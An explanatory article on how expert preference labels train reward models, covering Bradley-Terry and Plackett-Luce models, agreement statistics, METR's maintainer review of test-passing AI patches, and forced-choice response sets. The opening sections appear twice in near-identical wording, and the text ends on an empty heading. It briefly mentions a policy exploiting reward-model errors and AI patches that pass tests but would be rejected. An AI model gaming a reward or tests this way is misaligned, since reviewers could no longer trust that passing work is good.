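# Expert preference labels when several outputs are acceptable: ranking, disagreement and the reward models trained on them

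## How preference labels train a model

A preference label records that an annotator judged one output better than another for the same prompt. Developers train language models on these labels because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a readable program, but a person can usually pick the better of two. For specialised work, developers hire experts, meaning annotators chosen for a degree, licence or work experience in the relevant field, such as programmers for code and physicians for medical answers.

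Experts often find several outputs acceptable, meaning that each meets the requirements of the task, even if a better one exists. Such outputs are hard to rank, and two competent people may rank them differently without either making a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that preference data are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, so they cannot be treated as correct in the way that answers in a mathematics dataset can. How much this matters depends on how the training procedure uses each label.

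### The pipeline

The method took its current form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip, taking three to five seconds per answer. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train behaviours, including a backflip, for which the researchers had no hand-written measure of success. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts.

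Most later work builds on the method used to train InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. In the first, about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test and not for knowledge of any field, wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. In the second, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score. The reward model was itself a language model, but its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, was replaced by one that produces a single number.

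The third step needed no labels. The policy, the language model in training, generated outputs for another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The team subtracted a KL penalty from the scores to keep the policy from drifting into text for which those scores are meaningless. The penalty is weighted by β and grows as the policy departs from the model it started from. Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs.

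The method spread because annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) still treats the same three steps as the basic recipe, although developers now combine it with training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

A reward model learns about quality only from the pairs that somebody chose to compare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the source of the rejected outputs determines which distinctions the model can learn. For example, if every rejected program crashes, the labels contain no information about style.

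### An example: removing duplicates from a list

Suppose the prompt asks for Python code that removes duplicates from a list `xs` and keeps the remaining items in their original order. The model produces four outputs.

```python
# A
seen, out = set(), []
for x in xs:
    if x not in seen:
        seen.add(x)
        out.append(x)

# B
out = list(dict.fromkeys(xs))

# C
out = []
for x in xs:
    if x not in out:
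        out.append(x)

# D
out = list(set(xs))
```

Given `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, the first three return `[3, 1, 2]`. D may return `[1, 2, 3]` because a Python set does not preserve order, so D is wrong however short it is.

A, B and C are all acceptable for ordinary input, but they differ in ways that matter to some programmers and not to others. A is fast and spells out each step. B is also fast and fits on one line, but a reader has to know that a Python dictionary keeps its keys unique and in order. C checks each item against every item it has kept so far, which takes about five billion comparisons on a list of 100,000 distinct items. C's one advantage is that it works on items Python cannot hash, such as lists inside the list, while A and B stop with an error.

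### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that connects its scores with the choices people make. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which analysts have used to rank sports teams from match results. For a prompt x and two outputs y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it gives the probability that an annotator prefers the first:

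$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as the gap widens. Economists call the same equation the binary logit model of choice (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

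Training adjusts the scores so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. For a label that puts output y_w (the winner) above y_l (the loser), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model assigns rewards of 1.2 to A, 0.8 to B and −2 to D. The formula and the loss then give the following values.

| Pair | Reward gap | Probability that the first wins | Loss if the label favours the first | Loss if the label favours the second |
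|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| B and D | 2.8 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 2.86 |
| A and D | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

If an expert mistakenly ranks D above A, the loss is very large, and training on that label changes the scores a lot. A label comparing A and B produces a moderate loss whichever one the expert prefers.

Each label pulls on the reward gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave that label. At the scores above, each label for A widens the gap between A and B with a strength of 0.40, and each label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.60. Six labels for A and four for B therefore cancel out, and with labels in that ratio the gap settles at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all ten labels favour A, no label narrows the gap, so it grows for as long as training on the pair continues. Theoretical treatments add a small penalty on large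 scores to prevent this.

Rewards are meaningful only relative to each other. Adding 100 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so a reward of 1.2 does not show whether A is acceptable. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

### What has to be true for the formula to fit

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means assuming that a single number can represent an output's quality, whatever it is compared with. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons fit the model if and only if the odds for every pair can be written as a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each output. The odds must therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. If 60% of labels favour A over B and 60% favour B over C, the odds are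 1.5 in each case, so the odds of A over C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which means about 69% of labels favour A.

Experts can easily break this rule with preferences that form a cycle. They might prefer A to B because A is explicit, B to C because B is fast, and C to A because C handles unhashable items. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes deciding different comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training on such data returns the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones, with the most frequent pairs counting most. If experts make each of these three choices 60% of the time, and every pair has the same number of labels, the model gives A, B and C the same reward. It then predicts an even split for every pair, so the scores lose the pattern in the experts' choices.

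The basic formula also cannot represent ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the formula's limitations, because the two probabilities add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "equally good", let alone for outputs that are good in different respects.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states the assumption about annotators that matters most for expert labels. Each output has one fixed true value, and each annotator perceives that value with some personal bias and chooses the output that looks better to them. The Bradley-Terry formula results if the difference between an annotator's biases on the two outputs follows a logistic distribution, a type of bell-shaped curve, that is the same for every prompt and pair. The model therefore treats disagreement among annotators as random scatter around a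 standard they all share. That is a fair description of typing errors and lapses of attention. It seems to me a poor description of a programmer who has good reasons to want short code, and the formula cannot distinguish that programmer's preference from an error.

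## How preference labels train a model

A preference label records that an annotator judged one output better than another for the same prompt. Developers train language models on these labels because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a readable program, but a person who sees two can usually pick the better one. For specialised work, developers hire experts, meaning annotators with a degree, a licence or work experience in the relevant field, such as programmers for code and physicians for medical answers.

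Experts often find several outputs acceptable, meaning that each meets the requirements of the task even if a better one exists. Ranking such outputs is hard, and two competent people may rank them differently without either making a mistake. Preference labels are judgements made under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating them as ground truth, as one would the answers in a mathematics dataset. How much the disagreement matters depends on how the training procedure uses each label.

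### The pipeline

The method took its current form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train behaviours, such as a backflip, for which the researchers had no hand-written measure of success. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts.

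OpenAI then used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. OpenAI chose about 40 contractors by a screening test, not for knowledge of a particular field. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score. They built it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number.

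The third step needed no labels. The policy (the language model in training) generated outputs for another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The team subtracted a KL penalty from the score to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. This penalty, weighted by β, grows as the policy departs from the model it started from. Developers can repeat the last two steps with new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs.

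Annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) still presents the same three steps as the basic recipe, although developers now combine them with training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

In each pair of outputs compared, the rejected one may come from the current policy, an older version of it or a human writer. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this choice of source determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. For example, if every rejected program crashes, the labels give the reward model no information about style.

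### An example: removing duplicates from a list

Suppose the prompt is a request for Python code that removes duplicates from a list `xs` and keeps the remaining items in their original order. The model generates four outputs.

```python
# A
seen, out = set(), []
for x in xs:
    if x not in seen:
        seen.add(x)
        out.append(x)

# B
out = list(dict.fromkeys(xs))

# C
out = []
for x in xs:
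    if x not in out:
        out.append(x)

# D
out = list(set(xs))
```

Given `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, solutions A, B and C return `[3, 1, 2]`. D may return `[1, 2, 3]`, because a Python set does not preserve order, so D is wrong however short it is.

The differences between A, B and C matter to some programmers and not to others. A is fast and spells out each step. B is also fast and fits on one line, but a reader has to know that a Python dictionary keeps its keys unique and in order. C checks each item against every item it has kept so far, which takes about five billion comparisons on a list of 100,000 distinct items. But C works on items that Python cannot hash (convert to a fixed number for quick lookup), such as nested lists, while A and B stop with an error. For short lists of ordinary items, all three are acceptable.

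### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that connects its scores with the choices people make. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 and long familiar from the ranking of sports teams. For a prompt x and two outputs y₁ and y₂, it gives the probability that an annotator prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

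Here r(x, y) is the reward of output y. The formula depends only on the reward gap, which is the difference between the two scores. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as the gap widens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists know the same equation as the binary logit model of choice.

Training adjusts the scores so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. For a label that puts output y_w (the winner) above y_l (the loser), the loss is

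$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Say a reward model gives A a reward of 1.2, B 0.8 and D −2. The numbers work out as follows.

| Pair | Reward gap | Probability that the first wins | Loss if the label favours the first | Loss if the label favours the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| B and D | 2.8 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 2.86 |
| A and D | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

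The loss is very large when an expert mistakenly ranks D above A, but moderate when an expert compares A and B, whichever one the expert prefers.

Each label pushes the reward gap towards the preferred output with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model had given that label. At the scores above, each label for A widens the gap between A and B with a strength of 0.40, and each label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.60. Six labels for A and four for B therefore cancel out almost exactly, and the gap settles at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all ten labels favour A, no label narrows the gap, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on large scores to their analysis because the loss may otherwise have no minimum.

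Adding 100 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so no one can tell from a reward of 1.2 alone whether A is acceptable. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the answers the contractors wrote themselves averaged 0.

### What has to hold for the formula to fit

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means assuming that one number can represent an output's quality, whatever it is compared with. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons fit the model only if each output can be given a positive number such that the odds on any pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. The odds must then multiply along a chain of comparisons. If 60% of labels favour A over B and 60% favour B over C, the odds are 1.5 each time, so the odds of A over C must be 2.25, which means about 69%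 of labels favour A.

Experts can easily break this rule. They might prefer A to B because A is explicit, B to C because B is fast, and C to A because C handles unhashable items. Such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). Training still produces scores, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that these are the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones, with more weight on pairs that are compared more often. If experts choose A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, and every pair has the same number of labels, the closest fit gives all three outputs the same reward. It then predicts an even split for every pair, so the scores don't capture the cycle.

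The basic formula also cannot represent ties, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and leave none for outputs that are equally good, or good in different respects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this limitation first.

The assumption about annotators is probably the most troublesome one for expert labels. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe it in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each output has one fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value with some personal bias added, and picks the output that then looks better. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between the biases has a logistic distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve, for every prompt and every pair. This account treats disagreement as random scatter around a standard that all annotators share, which poorly describes a programmer who has good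 reasons to want short code.

The formula does not model even carelessness well. People misclick at some constant rate, however obvious the answer, but the formula's predicted error rate shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the predicted share of labels favouring A over D from 96% to 91%.

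### Two readings of 0.60

A probability of 0.60 for A over B can arise in two different situations. In one, A is slightly better, but the experts see so little difference that each would pick A about six times in ten if asked repeatedly. In the other, 60% of experts want explicit code and always pick A, while 40% want concise code and always pick B. If a hundred experts each labelled the pair once, they would produce about sixty labels for A and forty for B in both situations, and the reward model would learn the same reward gap.

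Sun and colleagues derive the formula from annotators who each judge consistently but differ from one another. They add that one could equally derive it from fixed values and a random element in each comparison, so the formula does not distinguish between the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this loss of information more generally, using "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but does not reach the reward model. Their standard example is the annotator's identity, since developers usually pool labels anonymously. Their model of a split population also loses the strength of each person's view, so an expert who finds B slightly neater cancels out one who finds A far safer.

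*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that anonymous pairwise comparisons, however many are collected, cannot identify the types of annotator who made them, and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary. Another option would be to record which expert gave each label and show some pairs to the same expert twice. Experts who barely see a difference will often reverse their choice, while those with a settled standard will not.

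In practice, a reward model's training data rarely include enough labels on one pair to show the sixty-forty split. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of competing language models. The site had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each output appears in only one comparison. The score of A therefore depends mostly on comparisons of similar programs, and a single expert's label may be the only direct comparison of A and B.

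### What developers do with the labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the preference labels. They then train the policy to write outputs that get a high score from the reward model, minus the KL penalty.

Best-of-n sampling uses the labels without changing the policy. The policy generates n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With the rewards above, if the policy generates A, B and D, the user always receives A, although four in ten experts would have chosen B.

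Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labels in one stage, with no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives a reward from the policy itself. This implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. DPO uses it in the Bradley-Terry loss, so training on each label raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. The update is larger when the implied reward ranks the pair in the wrong order.

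DPO removes the separate reward model from the RLHF pipeline but keeps the pipeline's assumptions. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, point out that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF in theory and relies on the same Bradley-Terry model. Like a reward model, DPO can't detect a split among experts over A and B.

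### Measuring agreement

Researchers report how far annotators agree with three main statistics. Suppose two experts score the four solutions from 1 to 5.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Expert 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The scores imply a preference for each of the six possible pairs. The experts agree on five pairs and disagree on A versus B. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which they agree, here 5/6 or 83%.

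Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e the agreement one would expect if each expert kept their overall habits but chose independently of the other. Say the labelling tool shows the pairs side by side in shuffled order, and Expert 1 picks the left output in three of the six pairs and Expert 2 in two. Chance agreement is then (3/6 × 2/6) + (3/6 × 4/6) = 0.50, and kappa is (0.83 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.67. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less.

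The intraclass correlation, which applies to numerical scores, estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs rather than from differences between experts scoring the same output. The simplest of its several versions, for two experts, is (M_b − M_w)/(M_b + M_w), where M_b is twice the variance of the outputs' average scores and M_w is the variance between the two experts' scores for the same output, averaged over all outputs. In the example, M_b is 5.5 and M_w is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.91.

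The two people disagree about which solution is best, yet their agreement looks near-perfect. Much of that agreement comes from including the wrong answer, D. Without it, the intraclass correlation drops to 0.64 and raw agreement to two pairs out of three. A dataset with many bad outputs will show high agreement even if its experts never agree on how to rank the good ones.

Agreement rates also depend on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), authors and hired annotators chose the same Reddit summary as best only 38% of the time, but they were choosing among four, where guessing gives 25%. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs, where guessing gives 50%, and found that annotators matched the researchers 77% of the time. If choices are spread evenly over the options, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.17 and 0.54. Agreement therefore improved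 even after correcting for chance, and Stiennon and colleagues credit their close supervision of the annotators. The researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with one another on 73% of pairs.

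## What a preference label records that a correct-or-incorrect label does not

A preference label records which of two acceptable programs an expert prefers, which a correct-or-incorrect label cannot do. But the preference label does not show whether either program is acceptable. Other formats have different trade-offs. Expert 1, who rated the duplicate-removal solutions 5, 4, 3 and 1, might record the following in seven common formats.

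| Format | What Expert 1 records | Pairs put in order, out of 6 | Shows which solutions are acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | A, B and C pass, D fails | 3 | Yes |
| Category | A and B "good", C "slow", D "wrong order" | 3, or 5 if someone ranks "good" above "slow" | Yes, if the categories separate right from wrong |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 6 | Only if the scale has a passing score |
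| Pairwise choice | A over B | 1 | No |
| Strength of preference | A slightly better than B | 1 | No |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | 6 | No |
| Every reasonable answer to "Which is best?" | A and B | 4 | No |

### Pass/fail and category labels

The pass/fail labels rank A, B and C above D but do not rank those three against each other. More pass/fail labels would not change this, because every careful grader passes all three. The labels also depend on what the grader checks. A test with 100,000 distinct items and a one-second limit would fail C, and a test with nested lists would fail A and B.

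Developers often use automated tests to assign correct-or-incorrect labels, but an expert may still reject a program that passes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code) for each issue, and automated tests check it. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which patches their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

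The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before it.

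Maintainers rejected many patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that broke the project's conventions. But they also rejected patches that broke other code or did not fix the issue, so a patch marked "pass" can still be incorrect. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor would get. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what models can do.

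The maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had accepted, yet they judged about 85% of those patches to be at least 80% of the way to a mergeable one. When experts' standards for acceptance differ slightly, accept-or-reject labels turn that small difference into opposite answers.

Tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI warns that tests from a project's history can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change rather than to accept every valid solution. METR had maintainers review some failed patches covering 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue, though it did not choose those patches at random.

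METR's maintainers also named the main reason for each rejection. A developer can learn what to fix from a category such as "breaks other code". But categories can't rank two patches with the same fault, and they can rank patches with different faults only if someone ranks the faults, as METR roughly does by severity. Rubrics give more detail than a single category because experts check several criteria separately.

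### Ratings, preferences and strength of preference

Ratings record the most information. Expert 1's ratings order all six pairs and also place D at the bottom of the scale. But the scale has only five steps, so an expert who considers A and B both excellent has to give both a 5, even if they prefer one. Two experts who think equally well of an output may also rate it differently, one giving it a 4 and the other a 3, which matters when a developer compares outputs that different people rated.

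A pairwise choice needs no shared scale, and it can capture a difference too small to show up in the ratings. But it has no zero point, so it doesn't show whether either program is good. "A over B" could describe two good programs, rated 5 and 4, or two bad ones, rated 2 and 1. If someone compares D only with a program that crashes, they will prefer D, and the label will look the same as the one for A over B.

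In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how much the choice between ratings and preferences matters by collecting both for the same prompts and answers. Three to five contractors per prompt rated two answers from 0 to 4, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could call both answers invalid but could not declare a tie. The prompts covered general topics, so the results may not carry over to experts judging specialised work.

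Under the guidelines, annotators were to choose "slightly better" only if neither answer was more correct or followed the instructions more closely, and "much better" if only one answer was correct. The strength label therefore restores only some of the information about correctness that a plain preference lacks. Annotators could still choose "slightly better" when both answers were equally wrong, or "much better" because of a major difference in readability.

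Wang and colleagues tried two ways to include preference strength in the Bradley-Terry loss, with m set to 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths. One subtracts m from the reward gap, so the loss stays high until the gap exceeds m. The other multiplies the loss by m, so one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. For the label "A slightly better than B" at the earlier reward gap of 0.4, the gradient that widens the gap has a size of 0.40 under the standard loss. Subtracting m raises it to 0.65, even though the expert saw only a slight difference, while multiplying by m leaves it at 0.40. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another option, which uses a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the strength as the training target.

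Wang and colleagues scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of outputs in which the better one is known. The score is the percentage of pairs that a model ranks correctly, averaged over four categories. The two most relevant here are "Chat-Hard", which mostly pairs good answers with excellent ones, and "Reasoning", which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in mathematics and code.

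| Reward model | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| The same, starting from the ratings model | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |

Models trained on ratings and on preferences did about equally well once the loss took account of preference strength, and a model trained on both did better than either. A further adjustment raised the combined model's score to 94.1. The plain Bradley-Terry model was the weakest of the four on pairs of good answers, where preferences might be expected to help most, and the strongest on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Part of Chat-Hard uses GPT-4's judgements as the right answers, so small differences there mean little.

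The difference in ratings correlated strongly with the preference (0.90), but annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing answers separates them more finely than rating them does. However, some of the preferences between equally rated answers may come from the guidelines, which told annotators to choose the shorter answer if everything else was equal. A label produced by that rule records length, and nothing in the reward model's training data distinguishes it from a judgement about quality.

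The comparison also leaves out many of the pairs that are hardest to rank. Before training, the team removed the 10% of tasks on which annotators' choices were too far apart and the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero.

Reward models trained on preferences also lack a fixed zero point. The ratings model typically gives scores between 0 and 4, and each step has a meaning, such as "mostly helpful" for 3. On RewardBench, the best preference-based model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, which can be interpreted only by comparing them with scores for other answers to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard every training example below a fixed quality therefore needs the ratings model.

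### Full rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

Ranking several outputs at once yields more information than a single choice but takes more effort, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to such rankings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains it as a sequence of choices: the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. For K outputs, numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

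$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry model. In the example, A has a reward of 1.2, B has 0.8 and D has −2. Suppose C has a reward of 0.2. A then ranks first with probability 0.48, B ranks first among the remaining three with probability 0.62, and C ranks above D with probability 0.90. The probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is the product of these, about 0.27. The ranking B, A, C, D has a probability of about 0.21.

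The formula gives odd results when some of the acceptable outputs are near-copies. Suppose the model also generates a copy of A with different variable names and the same reward. The probability that B ranks first then falls from 0.32 to 0.22, although an expert who wants short code has no reason to stop choosing B.

Ouyang and colleagues split their rankings into pairs instead of fitting this formula to them. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. Lambert adds that averaging the loss over those pairs keeps prompts with more outputs from dominating.

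In theory, splitting a ranking into pairs wastes information. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that fitting the pairs and fitting the whole ranking both converge on the true rewards, but that fitting the whole ranking gives more precise estimates with enough data. The proof assumes that annotators choose as the Plackett-Luce model predicts and that rewards are a linear function of known features. In practice the advantage may disappear. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared the two losses on the same ranked lists of simulated behaviour, and the pairwise loss was more stable and performed better on most tasks.

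A strict ranking doesn't allow ties, so an expert has to order A, B and C even if the differences seem trivial. It also doesn't show whether any of the outputs is acceptable, since an expert can just as well rank four broken programs. The expert could supply that information by marking where the acceptable outputs end. With a mark after C, a developer could recover the pass/fail labels and all six pairwise choices.

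### The same annotators, two formats

Label formats differ in how completely they record an opinion, but the question asked also affects the opinion itself, as Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They recruited 33 annotators in a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of answers from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Two annotators judged each pair. In one task, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In another, done at a different time, they saw both answers together, chose one or neither, and said how large the difference was.

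Overall agreement differed little between formats. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences labelled with their strength. This is evidence against the common view that people compare more reliably than they rate.

The individual labels changed much more. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the answer each annotator's ratings favoured with the same person's direct choice. The two matched only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate category. Two different annotators using the same format agreed almost as often, 54% of the time with ratings and 59% with direct choices.

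The difficult items also differed between ratings and preferences. The researchers called an item ambiguous if its two annotators' scores were at least three points apart. About 10% of the ratings and 13% of the preferences were ambiguous, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical.

Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency. Each annotator used each format only once, so the study can't show how often people would contradict themselves if asked the same question twice. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, and experts with a precise task would probably find quality easier to judge. Still, if experts disagree when comparing A and B directly, it seems worth asking them to rate each one separately before concluding that the programs themselves are hard to judge.

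### Forced choice and response sets

When a labelling tool makes every expert choose between A and B, the labels reflect a mix of real judgements, errors such as a misread line or a misclick, and whatever tips the choice when an expert considers both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this last influence a forced-choice selection effect and model it separately from error.

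Their alternative is to collect response sets, in which annotators select every answer they consider reasonable. An expert comparing A and B might select "A is better", "B is better" or both. Ignoring errors, the share of forced choices for A is

$$P(\text{choose A}) = P(\text{only A reasonable}) + f \cdot P(\text{both reasonable})$$

where f is the probability that an expert who considers both answers reasonable picks A. Three very different groups of a hundred experts then produce the same labels.

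| Only A reasonable | Only B reasonable | Both reasonable | f | Forced choices for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | (not needed) | 60 |
| 45 | 25 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |

Experts in the top row really disagree about A and B, while everyone in the bottom row would accept either answer. Errors make the labels even harder to interpret. If 5% of the experts in any row clicked the wrong button, the labels would divide 59 to 41.

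No statistical method can recover the right row from the forced choices alone. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices unless the task is "fully specified", meaning annotators have an option for every combination of reasonable answers. For pairwise comparisons, they recommend adding a clearly defined tie option. A single tie option would still not distinguish equally good outputs from incomparable ones, and to learn from ties, the reward model would need a formula with a third outcome.

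The study mainly tests automatic judges, language models that rate outputs in place of people. Developers usually select a judge by how well its ratings match people's forced choices. This can go wrong because people and models resolve doubt differently. For example, a person and a model may both find "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible, but if the person tends to answer "toxic" and the model "not toxic", their forced choices will often differ.

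In the final version of the study, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected the usual way performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets. In a toxicity task from an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets but the second worst by forced choices, which favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The 31% is a worst case and is partly based on simulation. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers constructed the human response sets under a range of assumptions about how people choose when they are unsure. The tasks covered properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, not the ranking of programs. In the simulations, the proposed remedy needed only about 100 items with both kinds of rating to select judges almost as well as complete response sets did. The researchers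 acknowledge that selecting every reasonable answer may take annotators more effort.

### Training on good and bad labels alone

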